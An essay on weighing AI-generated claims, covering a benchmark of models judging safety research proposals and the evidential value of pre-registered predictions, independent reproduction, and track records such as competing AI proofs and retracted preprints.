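AI systems that can prove famous theorems are still poor judges of ideas that nobody can verify quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

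In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. General progress had evidently not improved this kind of judgment, but with so few pairs it is risky to conclude that the newer models had become worse. The labels also record experts' opinions rather than which research succeeded. A model that correctly preferred a proposal the experts had underrated would lose points, so *TASTE* cannot measure whether a model recognises good ideas that experts miss. The results do suggest that an expert in such a field should not yet hand the decision to an AI judge, but three older kinds of evidence remain available.

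**Successful prediction.** A claimant can predict something that will happen if the claim is true and probably won't if it is false. The wording of an argument cannot influence an eclipse (Goldman's example) or the result of a drug trial. A successful prediction supports a heterodox claim over accepted opinion only if accepted opinion predicted something else. If both views predict that a patient will recover, the recovery has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives almost no reason to prefer either view.

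Correct predictions are weaker evidence when theories are easy to produce, because someone can produce many and present only the ones that succeeded. Someone who makes ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. But if a language model generates 1,000 theories, each with ten predictions that are no better than coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one theory has a perfect score. A reader who sees only that theory will be impressed. She needs to know how many others there were, so the claimant must register all the predictions beforehand. It also takes time to find out whether predictions are right, and some historical claims yield no testable predictions.

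**Independent reproduction** is still evidence that a claim is correct, because two groups are less likely to make the same fatal mistake than one is to make it alone. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which states that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Anthropic's proof gives a larger minimum size for the calculation than OpenAI's, so the second proof was not simply a copy of the first.

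However, different companies' models learn from much the same books and papers, so they can make the same errors. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, the wrong answers that had fooled one model also fooled models from other developers. If the shared error is accepted opinion itself, agreement between models is little evidence for an orthodox answer. It is stronger evidence for an unorthodox one, because the models had to depart from their training data in the same direction. This applies only if nobody told the models which conclusion to reach, for example by asking them all to defend the same theory.

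Reproduction in the laboratory is stronger evidence, because the way a second sample of an alloy behaves does not depend on what the experimenter has read. But reproduction is expensive, and a model can write a hundred plausible findings in the time a laboratory needs to plan a test of one, so no second team will ever test most of them. The absence of a reproduction is evidence against a claim only if somebody has seriously tried to reproduce it.

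The claimant's track record is still a useful sign of correctness. A record of correct proofs is hard to fake when independent people have checked them, because a source that is often wrong can't build such a record by writing better. It also lets an expert accept a surprising result before she understands it. In 2008 Aaronson judged unfamiliar proofs partly by whether the author used TeX. In November 2026 he wrote that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise.

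But a track record applies only to similar claims. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error caused all three withdrawals in October. It invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper's construction. None of the three had a Lean proof, as Maier notes, and OpenAI warns that its unformalised results may contain errors. A reader should therefore keep separate records for a company's formalised and unformalised proofs. She should also count the three withdrawn papers as one mistake, though a mistake in a widely used result can invalidate many others.

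Neither record is much evidence of how reliable the same company's models are when they argue about nutrition or the causes of a war. Those arguments have no Lean certificates, and the models may have learned to write them from human approval. Like good calibration, a good record on routine questions may not carry over to heterodox ones. Collecting a separate record means waiting for the answers, which in medicine can take ten years. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times.

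Judging claims by track record also favours people and companies that already have one. A Lean proof would have helped Heegner and Royen, who had no such record, because Lean's check does not depend on who submits the proof. In a field without such a checker, an outsider with a correct but unpopular theory can at best do what Ramanujan did and offer results that a sceptic could test without accepting the theory behind them.
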